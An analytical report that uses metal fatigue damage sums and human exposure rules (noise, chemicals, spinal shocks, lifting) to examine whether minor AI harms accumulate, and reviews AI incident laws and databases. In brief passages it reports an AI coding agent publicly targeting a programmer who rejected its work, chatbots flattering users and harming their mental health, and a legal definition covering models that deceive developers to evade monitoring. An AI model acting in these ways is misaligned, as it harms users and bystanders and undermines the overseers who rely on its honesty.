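An overload, a single load much stronger than the others, can do this, and can even make a part last longer. Schijve explains that an overload permanently stretches the metal at the tip of a crack or the root of a notch. Once the load is gone, the surrounding metal squeezes this stretched zone. Later loads have to overcome the squeeze before they can open the crack, so less of each load goes into lengthening it. The crack grows slowest only after its tip has moved some way into the squeezed zone.

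Manson and Halford saw an extreme case in aluminium specimens with a notch on one side. They bent the specimens under a high load until a small crack formed at the notch, then continued with a lower load. The cracked specimens should have had less than a normal life left at the lower load, but they lasted more than 100 times as long as uncracked ones. The crack had stopped growing, and the specimens eventually broke from the opposite side.

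The overload had done negative damage, measured by remaining life. Schijve argues that a single damage number cannot represent this. If an overload took the number below zero and later loads raised it again, it would pass through zero, the value for an unused part. But by then the metal would contain a crack and a permanently stretched zone. A correct description would need at least one more quantity, such as the stress locked into the metal.

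An earlier load can also make later loads more harmful. In 1956 Corten and Dolan published a model based on hundreds of tests on steel wires, which Hectors and De Waele summarise. It assumes that damage begins at many microscopic points and that weak loads can enlarge damage they could not have started. The number of cycles to failure under mixed loads is

N_g = N₁ / Σ αᵢ (Sᵢ/S₁)ᵈ

Here S₁ is the highest stress in the mixture, N₁ is the life at that stress, αᵢ is the share of cycles at stress Sᵢ, and d is a constant that testers measure.

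The Corten-Dolan rule also adds up fractions, but it takes them from a new S-N curve that starts at the most severe load and has exponent d. If d equals the exponent k in Basquin's law, the rule gives the same result as the Palmgren-Miner rule. A smaller d gives weak loads more weight. Suppose that k = 5, that the highest stress has a life of 1,000 cycles, and that 1 percent of cycles are at that stress and the rest at half of it. The part lasts about 24,400 cycles with d = 5 and about 13,900 with d = 4.

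In Corten and Dolan's formula, the loads interact but their order has no effect, so someone who found that order made no difference would still have to check for interactions. Order can also matter when the loads do not interact, as in Manson and Halford's damage curve.

Earlier loads can also alter the material and so change N for later loads. When Manson and Halford applied large strains to a cobalt alloy at high temperature, carbide particles formed inside it and hardened it. Small strains alone formed no particles, so the life measured under them no longer applied after a few large strains.

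By analogy, a severe AI incident could make later minor errors either less or more harmful. If an AI triage tool badly misjudges a patient, the hospital might tell nurses to check every recommendation, and they would then catch many of its smaller errors, much as an overload can slow a crack. But if an AI system leaked a customer's passwords, later leaks of minor details could become more useful to fraudsters, much as weak loads do more damage after a severe one in the model of Corten and Dolan. Nobody can tell from the metal tests which effect would be more common. In both cases, an investigator would need to know what the severe incident had changed, as well as the running total.

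### Damage that someone removes

Early fatigue damage consists of tiny cracks in a thin surface layer, so cutting away that layer removes the damage. When aircraft operators find small cracks in a bolt hole, they drill the hole slightly wider and insert a larger bolt. Before 1950, some engineers thought they could also remove fatigue damage by heating a part or by running it for a long time below its fatigue limit, but Schijve dismisses both ideas as illusions.

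Widening a bolt hole removes the cracked material around it, whereas an overload leaves the crack in place and slows its growth. Widening the hole does not affect cracks elsewhere in the wing, so an engineer could reset the damage sum for that hole but not for the whole aircraft.

The same distinction could matter for AI harms, again only as an analogy. If a bank deletes a false fraud warning that an AI system attached to a customer, it removes the source of the harm. If it only tells staff to treat such warnings with caution, the record stays but does less damage. Neither step undoes a landlord's refusal to rent the customer a flat in the meantime. Unlike metal, people may also recover with time, without any repair.

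### How wrong the rule is in practice

The size of the error depends heavily on the mixture of loads. Manson and Halford used results from Webber and Levy, who had tested an aluminium alloy under nine mixtures of three stresses, 15 times each. The Palmgren-Miner rule overestimated the life by 37 percent on average, and the double linear rule by 12 percent.

Those mixtures were a fairly easy test of the rule, because the middle stress did most of the damage. If one load level dominates, nearly any method gives a similar answer. For the same reason, the Palmgren-Miner rule and the double linear rule gave similar predictions for a jet engine disc, at 306 and 279 blocks of loads respectively. Manson and Halford calculated that the two rules could differ by a factor of five or more for other combinations of loads.

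Much larger errors appeared in tests for the Space Shuttle's main engines. Parts of those engines undergo a few strong loads when the engine starts and stops, and many weak vibrations in between. For a cobalt alloy loaded this way, the Palmgren-Miner rule predicted lives up to ten times too long. Hectors and De Waele, citing a survey by Schütz, report that overestimates by a factor of ten or more were not uncommon under random loads.

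eFatigue gives a more favourable picture, with damage sums at failure usually between 0.3 and 1.0 and close to 1 for random loads. The disagreement is hard to settle, since materials, part shapes and load patterns differ between test programmes. Sonsino (2005), in *Principles of Variable Amplitude Fatigue Design and Testing*, says that real damage sums scatter over a wide range for reasons that researchers do not entirely understand. He concludes that engineers have to test parts under realistic loads.

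Some of the error comes from the values of N rather than from the addition. Testers normally measure N on new specimens, but most loads in service fall on parts that have already been loaded. Dowling describes tests in which Topper and Sandor strained specimens hard for ten cycles before measuring N. With these values, the damage fractions added up to nearly one for an aluminium alloy and a steel, whether severe or mild loads came first.

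Dowling built on this method and predicted the lives of 83 aluminium specimens under complicated loads before testing them. Every prediction was within a factor of three of the actual life, and more than 90 percent were within a factor of two. A count of AI harms could likewise take its severity weighting from people who had already been exposed for some time, but it would then overstate the harm to newcomers.

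Dowling's method also depended on counting the loads properly. In one older method, a small dip in the middle of a large load cycle splits it into several smaller cycles. Because damage rises steeply with severity, the calculated total then falls, even though the dip did nothing to reduce the damage. Dowling avoided this by counting the large cycle whole and adding the small one to it. An investigator could easily make a similar mistake with a long, harmful chatbot conversation. If k = 5 and the investigator splits one event into ten, each with a tenth of its severity, the calculated damage falls to a ten-thousandth of what it was.

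### Why standards keep the rule and lower the permitted sum

Engineers have had many alternatives to Miner's rule. Fatemi and Yang (1998), in *Cumulative fatigue damage and life prediction theories*, sorted them into six families, and researchers have added more since. Hectors and De Waele found that none of the non-linear models had gained wide acceptance. Many of them require extra material constants or a known sequence of loads, but the designer of a bridge does not know which lorries will cross it or in what order.

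Schijve admits that the rule conflicts with what is known about fatigue, but he sees no fully rational replacement and says engineers can only hope for a rough estimate from it. They usually keep the rule but stop before the damage sum D reaches one. Limiting the sum to 0.5 allows half as many loads as the rule would, and limiting it to 0.2 allows a fifth.

According to Deul, Slange and colleagues (2026), in *Validity of High-cycle Variable Amplitude Lifetime Estimates of Steel Welded Joints*, the European standard for steel structures permits a damage sum of 1. The British standard generally does too, but advises 0.5 if the loads include high tension or the designer is unsure what the loads will be.

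Deul and colleagues compared the standards with 372 tests on welded steel joints under varying loads. The European standard of 2005 sets its S-N curves so that about 5 percent of joints should fail earlier than predicted, but 13 percent did. Most of the early failures came from one set of tests in which an unusually large share of the cycles was below the fatigue limit. Without that set, 1 percent of joints failed early. So the predictions were too cautious for joints under mostly strong loads and too optimistic for joints under mostly weak ones, even though this standard already gives some weight to cycles below the limit.

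Lowering the permitted damage sum corrects this poorly, because it shortens every predicted life, including those that were already too short. Deul and colleagues would prefer to change the part of the S-N curve that covers weak loads. In a count of minor AI harms, a cautious limit on D would likewise hide an error in the weight given to weak events without correcting it.

The permitted sum should also be lower when an engineer wants more certainty. Slange, Deul and colleagues (2026), in *Effective notch stress, random fatigue limit ...*, note that guidelines often use 0.5 or 0.2 without explicitly calculating reliability, so they calculated it from about 480 tests on welded joints. In their damage model, the sum at failure averaged 1.09, close to the ideal value of 1, but individual joints typically varied by a factor of about two in either direction. For 90 percent confidence that 99 percent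 of joints would survive, the permitted sum had to be about 0.2.

The low figure therefore comes mainly from differences between joints. For most of these tests, a plain linear sum was nearly as accurate as the more complicated model. Slange and colleagues add that the guidelines are more cautious than necessary because they combine a low permitted sum with an S-N curve that already allows for weak specimens.

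Because people vary so much, a permitted sum for AI harms might have to be lower still. Choosing it in the same way would require records of the harms suffered by several hundred people or institutions, including many that later reached the bad outcome.

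## Rules of the same form already used for human exposure

Researchers do have records of that size for some physical harms. They and regulators already add up fractions of exposure to judge whether noise, chemicals, jolts or lifting will injure people. The evidence is much better for some of these sums than for others.

### The workplace noise dose

American law limits how long a worker may spend at each sound level. The limit is 8 hours at 90 decibels (dB), and every extra 5 dB halves it. Keeping to each limit separately is not enough. Under OSHA's *Occupational noise exposure*, a standard from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the employer must add the fractions. OSHA's *Noise Exposure Computation* gives the total as a percentage:

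D = 100 × (C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + …)

C is the number of hours the worker spends at a sound level, and T is the number of hours allowed at that level. The table shows an 8-hour shift.

| Sound level | Hours worked | Hours allowed | Share of the daily dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 dB | 2 | 16 | 12.5% |
| 90 dB | 3 | 8 | 37.5% |
| 95 dB | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 100 dB | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Whole shift | 8 | | 150% |

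Every exposure is within its own limit, but the total is half as much again as the law allows.

The allowed hours, T, take the place of the S-N curve, although T is not a time to failure. NIOSH, the American research institute for occupational safety, counts a worker's hearing as impaired if the faintest sounds the worker can hear at four test pitches average more than 25 dB. NIOSH estimates that 40 years at the legal limit of 90 dB raises the share of workers with impaired hearing by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 points at 85 dB. A dose of 100 percent is therefore an alarm threshold, set at a risk that regulators accepted.

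These estimates come from surveys that NIOSH carried out between 1968 and 1971. According to NIOSH's *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998), the researchers collected more than 4,000 hearing tests and used 1,172 of them, from 792 workers in noisy jobs and 380 in quiet ones. They left out anyone whose exposure they could not express as one continuous sound level, so the surveys are better evidence for the risk at each level than for how to add exposures at different levels. The surveys also included too few workers exposed to less than 85 dB for a firm estimate of their risk. New surveys would not easily fill this gap, because many workers have worn hearing protectors since the early 1980s.

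NIOSH recommends a stricter limit than the legal one. It allows 8 hours at 85 dB and halves the allowed time for every extra 3 dB. Since 3 dB doubles the sound energy, this treats equal amounts of energy as equally harmful. In Basquin's law, with severity measured as sound energy, k is 1 under the NIOSH rule and about 0.6 under the legal one. The shift in the table has a dose of about 800 percent under the NIOSH limits and 150 percent under the legal ones.

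The legal figure of 5 dB comes from an assumption about recovery. In the 1960s, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences assumed that the temporary hearing loss after one day of noise would predict the permanent loss after many years. Quiet breaks reduce the temporary loss, so the committee allowed more noise if there were breaks. Later groups simplified its criteria until only the 5 dB figure remained, and the Department of Labor applied it to all noise, with or without breaks. Research has not confirmed a simple link between temporary and permanent loss. Animals' ears recover somewhat in quiet periods, but NIOSH expects little or no benefit from breaks in factories, where they are irregular and still fairly loud.

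The dose also resets to zero each day. Once the daily dose reaches 50 percent, OSHA requires employers to test workers' hearing every year to catch damage that the daily figure misses. The first test must follow 14 hours without workplace noise, to help keep temporary hearing loss out of the result. If a worker's hearing later worsens by an average of 10 dB at three frequencies, the employer must normally provide hearing protectors, or better ones if the worker already has them.

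The main scientific dispute is over whether the equal-energy rule holds for hammer blows and other sudden noises. In a study of more than 81,000 Swedish construction workers, those exposed to sudden noise had lost more hearing than those exposed to steady noise of the same energy. But among 76 men in drop forges, hearing loss was close to what the rule predicted. NIOSH includes sudden noise in the sum because leaving it out would ignore part of the dose. Later evidence favours the view that sudden noise does more harm than its energy alone would predict. *Epidemiological characteristics of hearing loss associated with noise temporal structure* cites a pooled analysis from China in which steady noise mixed with sudden bursts roughly doubled the odds of hearing loss. *Developing a guideline for measuring workplace non-Gaussian noise exposure* proposes keeping the sum but adjusting the measured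 sound level for how uneven the noise is.

### Eight chemicals below their no-effect levels

The noise dose adds exposures at different times. Toxicologists use a similar sum for different chemicals that are present together:

c₁/E₁ + c₂/E₂ + … = 1

Here c is the concentration of a chemical in the mixture, and E is the concentration at which that chemical alone would produce a chosen effect. The rule, called concentration addition, predicts that the mixture produces the effect when the fractions add up to one. E comes from each chemical's dose-response curve, as N comes from the S-N curve, and the chosen effect corresponds to failure.

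Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "nothing"*, tested the rule on eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, which is used in some plastics. They used yeast genetically modified to change colour in response to oestrogen. Kortenkamp writes in *Endocrine Disruption* that the team first measured a dose-response curve for each chemical and calculated the concentration that would give 1 percent of the maximum effect. They then mixed all eight chemicals, each at half that concentration. At that concentration, no single chemical would have had a measurable effect alone, but the mixture had a clear effect, very close to the prediction.

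The effect was much larger than the sum of the eight separate effects, but this can happen without the chemicals strengthening one another. Suppose that the effect of each chemical grows with the square of its concentration, which is at the steep end of the range for these chemicals. Half the 1-percent concentration then has an effect of 0.25 percent, and eight such effects add up to 2 percent. But if the chemicals are interchangeable, eight half-doses equal four times the 1-percent concentration, and their effect is 16 percent. Adding doses can therefore predict the combined effect when adding the separate effects does not, just as adding damage fractions can work for metal even when damage speeds up.

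The team also tried a rule for chemicals that act independently, but its prediction was too low. Kortenkamp calculates that even under that rule, 100 chemicals with an effect of 1 percent each would have a joint effect of 63 percent.

He also shows why a "no-effect level" can mislead. It is the highest tested dose at which researchers could not distinguish the effect from chance, so it depends on the test's precision. For one form of the pesticide DDT, the fitted curve implied an effect of about 9 percent of the maximum at the no-effect level. A trial that finds no harm from one AI product could similarly miss a small effect that matters to people who use several.

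In another experiment, Kortenkamp's group combined 11 weak chemicals with oestradiol, the natural hormone. Each chemical's effect was too small to measure alone, but together they almost doubled the hormone's effect. A bearer already under a strong load may therefore be affected by weak loads that seem negligible beside it.

Neither experiment tests accumulation over time. The yeast was exposed to all the chemicals at once, so there was no recovery between exposures. When Kortenkamp presented the results, a scientist in the audience objected that a whole body has feedback controls that yeast lacks. Kortenkamp agreed that animals would need their own tests, and added that one chemical might change how the body processes another. His later review, *Ten Years of Mixing Cocktails*, reports good evidence that the sum works for hormone-disrupting chemicals of the same category, such as those that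 imitate oestrogen.

### Repeated shocks to the spine

Drivers of tractors, military vehicles and fast boats receive many jolts through their seats. The international standard ISO 2631-5 estimates the risk to the lower spine with a dose that comes directly from the Palmgren-Miner rule. Under the first edition, ISO's *Mechanical vibration and shock* (2004), an engineer measures acceleration at the seat and uses a model to calculate the acceleration of the spine. The peaks A₁, A₂ and so on then give the dose:

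D = (A₁⁶ + A₂⁶ + …)^(1/6)

Unlike the damage sum, this D is an acceleration, the size of a single shock that would do as much damage as all the shocks combined. The sixth power corresponds to Basquin's law with k = 6, so a shock twice as strong does 64 times as much damage.

Robinson and Morrison explain in *Characterization Of The Health Hazard Associated With Exposure To Repeated Mechanical Shock* that the exponent k = 6 is a cautious estimate for bone, for which a review had reported exponents from 5 to 7.7. A shock one-third as strong as another does 1/243 as much damage if k is 5, 1/729 as much if k is 6, and about 1/4,700 as much if k is 7.7.

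The standard lets engineers ignore peaks that are a third of the highest peak or less, which is reasonable if there are only a few of them. But 7,290 peaks of exactly a third together do ten times as much damage as the highest peak. Including them raises D by only about 49 percent, because taking the sixth root shrinks the difference. In a count of minor AI harms, the same shortcut could leave out most of the damage.

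Failure means damage to a vertebral endplate, the thin layer of bone between a vertebra and the disc next to it. Robinson and Morrison compare the dose with the strength of spinal joints from cadavers, and use the variation in strength between people to calculate a probability of injury. One of their simulated drivers receives 32 shocks of 0.3 g and 0.6 g every five minutes and has a 1 percent chance of injury after ten years of daily driving. With shocks of 0.5 g and 1.0 g, the chance is 11 percent, and with shocks of 2 g, it reaches 95 percent after a year.

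Researchers have had few injury records to check these predictions against. The 2004 edition stated that no one had validated the method epidemiologically. The second edition, ISO's *Mechanical vibration and shock* (2018), still reports no systematic validation, and ISO confirmed that edition in 2023. According to ISO, validation is difficult because an injury can take years to appear, engineers have to estimate a lifetime's dose from short samples, and endplate damage often looks the same whether jolts, heavy lifting or disease caused it. ISO nevertheless considers the dose useful for comparing exposures, such as those with and without a protective measure.

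Like the Palmgren-Miner rule, the formula has no term for recovery. Cameron, Morrison and colleagues (1997), in *Development of a Standard for the Health Hazard Assessment of Mechanical Shock*, a report for the US Army, note that theories of fatigue failure ignore the repair of living tissue. They had volunteers sit on a shaking platform for four hours a day on five consecutive days. Some felt pain and stiffness for up to 72 hours afterwards, but their ratings of tiredness and severity returned to the starting level overnight. Muscle and blood tests showed no build-up of harm over the week. The volunteers were healthy men aged 19 to 40, and safety rules limited the shocks, so the results don't rule out slow damage over years of driving.

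### The Lifting Fatigue Failure Tool

Heavy lifting also compresses the lower spine, and here researchers have compared a damage sum with injury records. Gallagher, Sesek and colleagues (2017), in *Development and validation of an easy-to-use risk assessment tool*, present the Lifting Fatigue Failure Tool (LiFFT). The user enters the weight of each load, its greatest horizontal distance from the spine and the number of lifts per day. From the weight and the distance, the tool estimates the compression of the spine as a percentage P of the strength of an average spine. The number of lifts to failure is then

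N = 902,416 × e^(−0.162P)

This S-N curve comes from experiments in which researchers repeatedly compressed segments of cadaver spines until they failed. A typical segment lasts about 7,000 cycles when loaded to 30 percent of its strength and about 270 when loaded to 50 percent. Each lift contributes 1/N, and the tool adds up these contributions over a working day.

In one example, a worker lifts 13 kilograms at a distance of 40 centimetres 400 times a day. The daily damage is 0.0043. If this damage simply added up from day to day, the average spine would fail after about 230 working days. Gallagher and colleagues instead convert the daily figure into a risk by comparing it with injury records, and rate this job as a moderate risk of 25 percent. Living tissue, unlike a cadaver's, repairs itself, and their tool allows for this only indirectly, through the injury records.

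The user guide, *Guidance on the Use of the Lifting Fatigue Failure Tool (LiFFT)*, interprets the percentage as the chance that a job is high-risk. In one of its examples, every group of lifts has a low or moderate risk, but the whole job scores 45 percent.

Gallagher and colleagues tested the tool on two existing datasets. The first covered 235 manufacturing jobs in which workers repeated a single task. Of these, 111 were high-risk, with at least 12 injuries per 200,000 working hours, and 124 were low-risk, with no injuries or staff turnover in three years. The odds that a job was high-risk were about 33 times as high in the tenth of jobs with the most damage as in the tenth with the least, although the confidence interval ran from about 7 to 169.

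The second set came from a car manufacturer and included 304 workers who handled loads, some of whom did as many as six different tasks. The researchers could use only this set to test whether damage from different tasks adds up. They tried six definitions of a back problem, and the damage sum was significantly related to four of them. The other two had very few cases.

The sum accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the first set and 72 to 95 percent for the four significant outcomes in the second. These figures overstate the tool's performance because the researchers first sorted the data into ten or five groups by damage, which averages out many of the differences between individual jobs and workers. They also left medium-risk jobs out of the first set, which sharpens the contrast.

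The tool is less accurate for individual cases. Gallagher and colleagues chose a daily damage of 0.03 as the dividing line between low and high risk, after preliminary analyses of the same data. At least 90 percent of the low-risk jobs and of the workers without back problems fell below this line. However, so did half of the high-risk jobs in the first set and 69 to 84 percent of the car workers with back problems, depending on the definition. A low total is therefore weak evidence that a worker is safe.

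Gallagher and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show that the damage causes back pain, and that showing this would require following workers over time. A relation between total damage and back pain also does not prove that the effects of different tasks add up, since a job's worst task might predict pain nearly as well. Better measurement might help settle this. *A Fatigue Failure Framework* (2025) describes a case study in which researchers used sensors to record workers' movements, estimated the changing load on the lower back and added up the load cycles using the Palmgren-Miner rule.

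### Conditions for a valid transfer

| Rule | Bearer | Mechanism of harm | Measured dose | Observed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise dose | One worker's hearing | Damage to the inner ear | Sound level and hours | Hearing tests of 1,172 workers |
| Concentration addition | One yeast culture | Activation of one receptor | Concentration | Measured effects of each chemical and the mixture |
| ISO 2631-5 | One driver's lower spine | Fatigue of bone | Acceleration at the seat | Mainly cadaver tests |
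| LiFFT | One worker's lower back | Fatigue of spinal tissue | Weight, distance and number of lifts | Cadaver tests and two sets of injury data |

Each sum applies to a single person or thing that bears the harm. If two workers each have a noise dose of 60 percent, both are within the limit, and the combined 120 percent doesn't measure the risk to either worker's hearing. A company that added up all the minor harms its chatbot did to a million users would make the same mistake, unless the harm accumulated in something those users share, such as an institution.

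As in metals, the exposures in a sum also need to do harm by the same mechanism. A worker's noise dose can't be meaningfully added to the damage from lifting. But the sources can differ, as the eight chemicals did. If several AI products flatter the same person, their effects might add up even though each developer finds its own product harmless.

All four rules use a dose that investigators can measure before any harm appears. A sound meter gives the same reading whether or not a worker later goes deaf. A count of AI harms would need a similar measure of severity, perhaps how often a chatbot endorses a user's false belief. If investigators rated severity by how badly the user was later affected, the count could not predict that harm.

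None of the formulas subtracts damage as the exposed person recovers. The noise rule and LiFFT restart the sum each day and rely on health records to link daily exposure to its effects over years. This works for jobs that are much the same from day to day. Someone's use of AI can change a lot within a few months, so a daily total might be a poor measure of long-term harm, and a lifetime total would ignore recovery.

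The hardest condition to meet is having observed failures to test the rule against. ISO 2631-5 has a clear bearer of the harm, a plausible mechanism and a precise dose, but after two editions it still lacks systematic validation against injury records. A count of minor AI harms would have even less support, because it would have no equivalent of the cadaver tests behind ISO 2631-5.

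## What AI incident rules and databases leave out

Some laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents, and researchers have spent years compiling public databases of press reports about AI harm. Both sources contain some of the bad outcomes but very few of the minor harms. To estimate N, an analyst would need to know how many minor harms each person had suffered and who later had a bad outcome.

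### What the laws require

The European Union's definition is the broadest. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must report any "serious incident" to the authorities. Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
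- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from 2 to 15 days, depending on the type and severity of the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker. As adopted, the Act applies this reporting duty from 2 August 2026, but a later package of amendments, the "digital omnibus", may have changed the timetable for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on draft guidance for providers. The Commission has a separate template for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

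A breach of fundamental rights has no minimum size, so a single discriminatory rejection might count. But Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that this is hard to apply, because a provider would first have to list every relevant obligation, decide what breaches each one, and work out how a breach would show up in its own data.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" and gives developers 15 days to report one to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death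 or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

| Event | Harm that must have occurred |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of people |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of people |
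| A "catastrophic risk" materialises | Harm from that risk |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The law's best-known figures, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage, are part of its definition of catastrophic risk, not a general minimum for reporting. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights if even one person is injured as a result. Gomez and colleagues write that property damage would also be enough, but they cite the law's chapter on whistleblowers, and the chapter on reporting requires death or bodily injury.

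The definition of catastrophic risk excludes accumulated harm, because the deaths, injuries or damage must arise from "a single incident". Serious injuries to 51 people in 51 unrelated incidents would not qualify. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. These conditions exclude flattery, bias and emotional dependence, however many people they affect.

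New York's RAISE Act has the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Under the New York State Senate's text, developers must report one within 72 hours of determining or reasonably believing that it has happened. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so as of December 2026 nobody has to report under it. A new state office will be able to add reporting requirements, which could in principle cover smaller harms.

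The two American laws can fail to cover a bad outcome as well as the small events before it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourteen-year-old who formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. Such a death would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California, even if a frontier model were involved. Nobody stole the weights, the developer did not lose control of the model in the usual sense, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. EU rules list death as an outcome, but the provider would have to accept that its system had led to it.

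### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether reporting rules cover the incidents they should. They drew up eight criteria from AI laws and from rules in fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, then worked through ten incidents by hand.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Was AI a cause of the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this area, as they often do for military uses? |
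| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones, so that they should count as a group? |
| 5. Harm | Has a recognised kind of harm reached Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? |
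| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? |

An incident escalates to international coordination if it meets the third criterion, or if it is severe and spreads across borders. A lesser warning sign leads to an alert, and the assessor discards any other incident. For each incident, the researchers asked which criterion would have triggered a response and what evidence was available at the time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see whether the result changed.

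| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored cyber-espionage using Claude Code; sexualised images from Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed; Israeli military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

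The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, like the espionage case, but less well for harms that build up.

Ten incidents are too few to represent every kind of AI risk. The researchers chose them to cover several kinds, so five escalations in ten is not a detection rate. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some steps differently and recommend exercises with outside participants to check the results. Most importantly, they were testing their own criteria. SB 53 and the EU AI Act have no equivalent of the fourth criterion, so a case that escalated here might not be reportable under either law.

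### The Grok and ChatGPT cases

Two of the escalated cases consisted almost entirely of events each below the threshold. In the first, thousands of people acting separately used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of people, including children, without their consent. At the peak they made about 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score Level 2 or 3 on their five-level scale, while millions together reach Level 4 or 5.

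The other case is psychological harm from chatbots. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. They also mention reports of hospitalisations and deaths. No particular event set off the harm, and a typical conversation would not have met the threshold by itself.

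In both cases, the assessors could not say whether the harm would have happened without one particular image or conversation. The pattern criterion let them treat the events as a group instead, and both groups escalated.

However, the paper's account of the scores doesn't fit that result. Escalation on grounds of harm requires Level 4 in at least one category. When the researchers applied the scale's numerical descriptions, both cases reached Level 3 in several categories but Level 4 in none. The scale has no good descriptions for psychological distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity, and the criteria include no way to combine scores from different categories. Under a strict reading of the criteria, neither case qualified for escalation. The researchers note that regulators clearly treated both harms as severe, which may have swayed their own judgement.

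Checking each category separately can miss an excessive total, as it would have for the noisy shift in the earlier example. But adding up several Level 3 scores would not give a proper damage sum, because the levels only rank harms and are not fractions of anything. Injured dignity and emotional dependence also may not bring a person closer to the same outcome.

Grouping also combines harms to many people, whereas D measures the damage to one person. The figure of 6,700 images an hour does not show whether a particular woman appeared in one image or in hundreds.

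The ChatGPT figure has a similar gap. It describes a typical week and doesn't show whether the 500,000 people are largely the same from week to week or mostly new each time. Many of them would be accumulating exposure in this state only if they were largely the same people. The figure also doesn't show how many became ill because of ChatGPT, since people who are already ill use it too.

### Harm without a beginning or an end

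Gomez and colleagues call the ChatGPT case a standing condition, meaning an ongoing, low-severity harm that affects a large population and has no distinct start or end. Their other examples are gradual manipulation and the slow decline of reliable public information.

Reporting rules work poorly for harms that are always present. If such a harm occurs in many countries, it always meets the criteria for international spread. If regulators treat it as a reason to escalate, they will escalate constantly, and escalation will soon stop signaling anything unusual. If they don't, they ignore a harm that may affect hundreds of thousands of people. Gomez and colleagues would rather have regulators respond to an abnormal change in the rate of harm than to its presence.

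Adding up minor harms across companies would first require them to measure the same thing. OpenAI counts users who show signs of certain mental illnesses, while Anthropic has examined 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential". Anthropic found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The two companies study overlapping subjects, but nobody can add their figures or compare them directly.

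The lack of separate events is less of a problem for a damage sum than for an incident report. Factory noise is also continuous, and a noise dose counts hours of exposure. A damage sum for chatbot use could likewise count the hours a user spends at each level of severity, if someone could measure severity and knew how many hours a person can tolerate at each level.

### Databases of single events

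Public databases can record much smaller harms than the laws cover. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest, lists harms and near misses that the press, courts or companies have made public. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors that a corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension may qualify. Editors need to be able to identify a specific event or a traceable series of events.

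Under the guide, editors normally exclude aggregate claims that do not describe a bounded episode. They file a study that reports a pattern without individual cases as an "issue", a category for harm that has yet to occur or be detected. An ongoing harm can therefore be filed as hypothetical.

Editors also should not create a separate record for every image or post in a campaign. Gomez and colleagues, for instance, list the Grok images under one incident number. Grouping keeps the database easy to search, but one record for thousands of images does not preserve the number of events, n, which a damage fraction requires.

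*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how hard it can be to fit a long-running harm into a record. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm began to play a part, and the end of the harm is just as hard to date, because many families fell into serious financial difficulty and many children went into foster care. Editors had to choose between one record for the whole scandal and one for each family. A damage sum would need a record for each family, with every demand and refusal listed separately.

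Some harms may not be visible in any one person. Paeth and colleagues mention a report that YouTube's algorithm recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. Nobody could identify a viewer who had clearly been harmed, but the editors included the case because of the possible harm to society. The 2026 guide seems stricter about such cases, although its exclusions are presumptions that editors can set aside.

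These choices affect research that relies on the databases. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. Both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden. The researchers warn that harms that build up over time are therefore unlikely to appear, and chose not to guess which incidents might be early signs of such harms.

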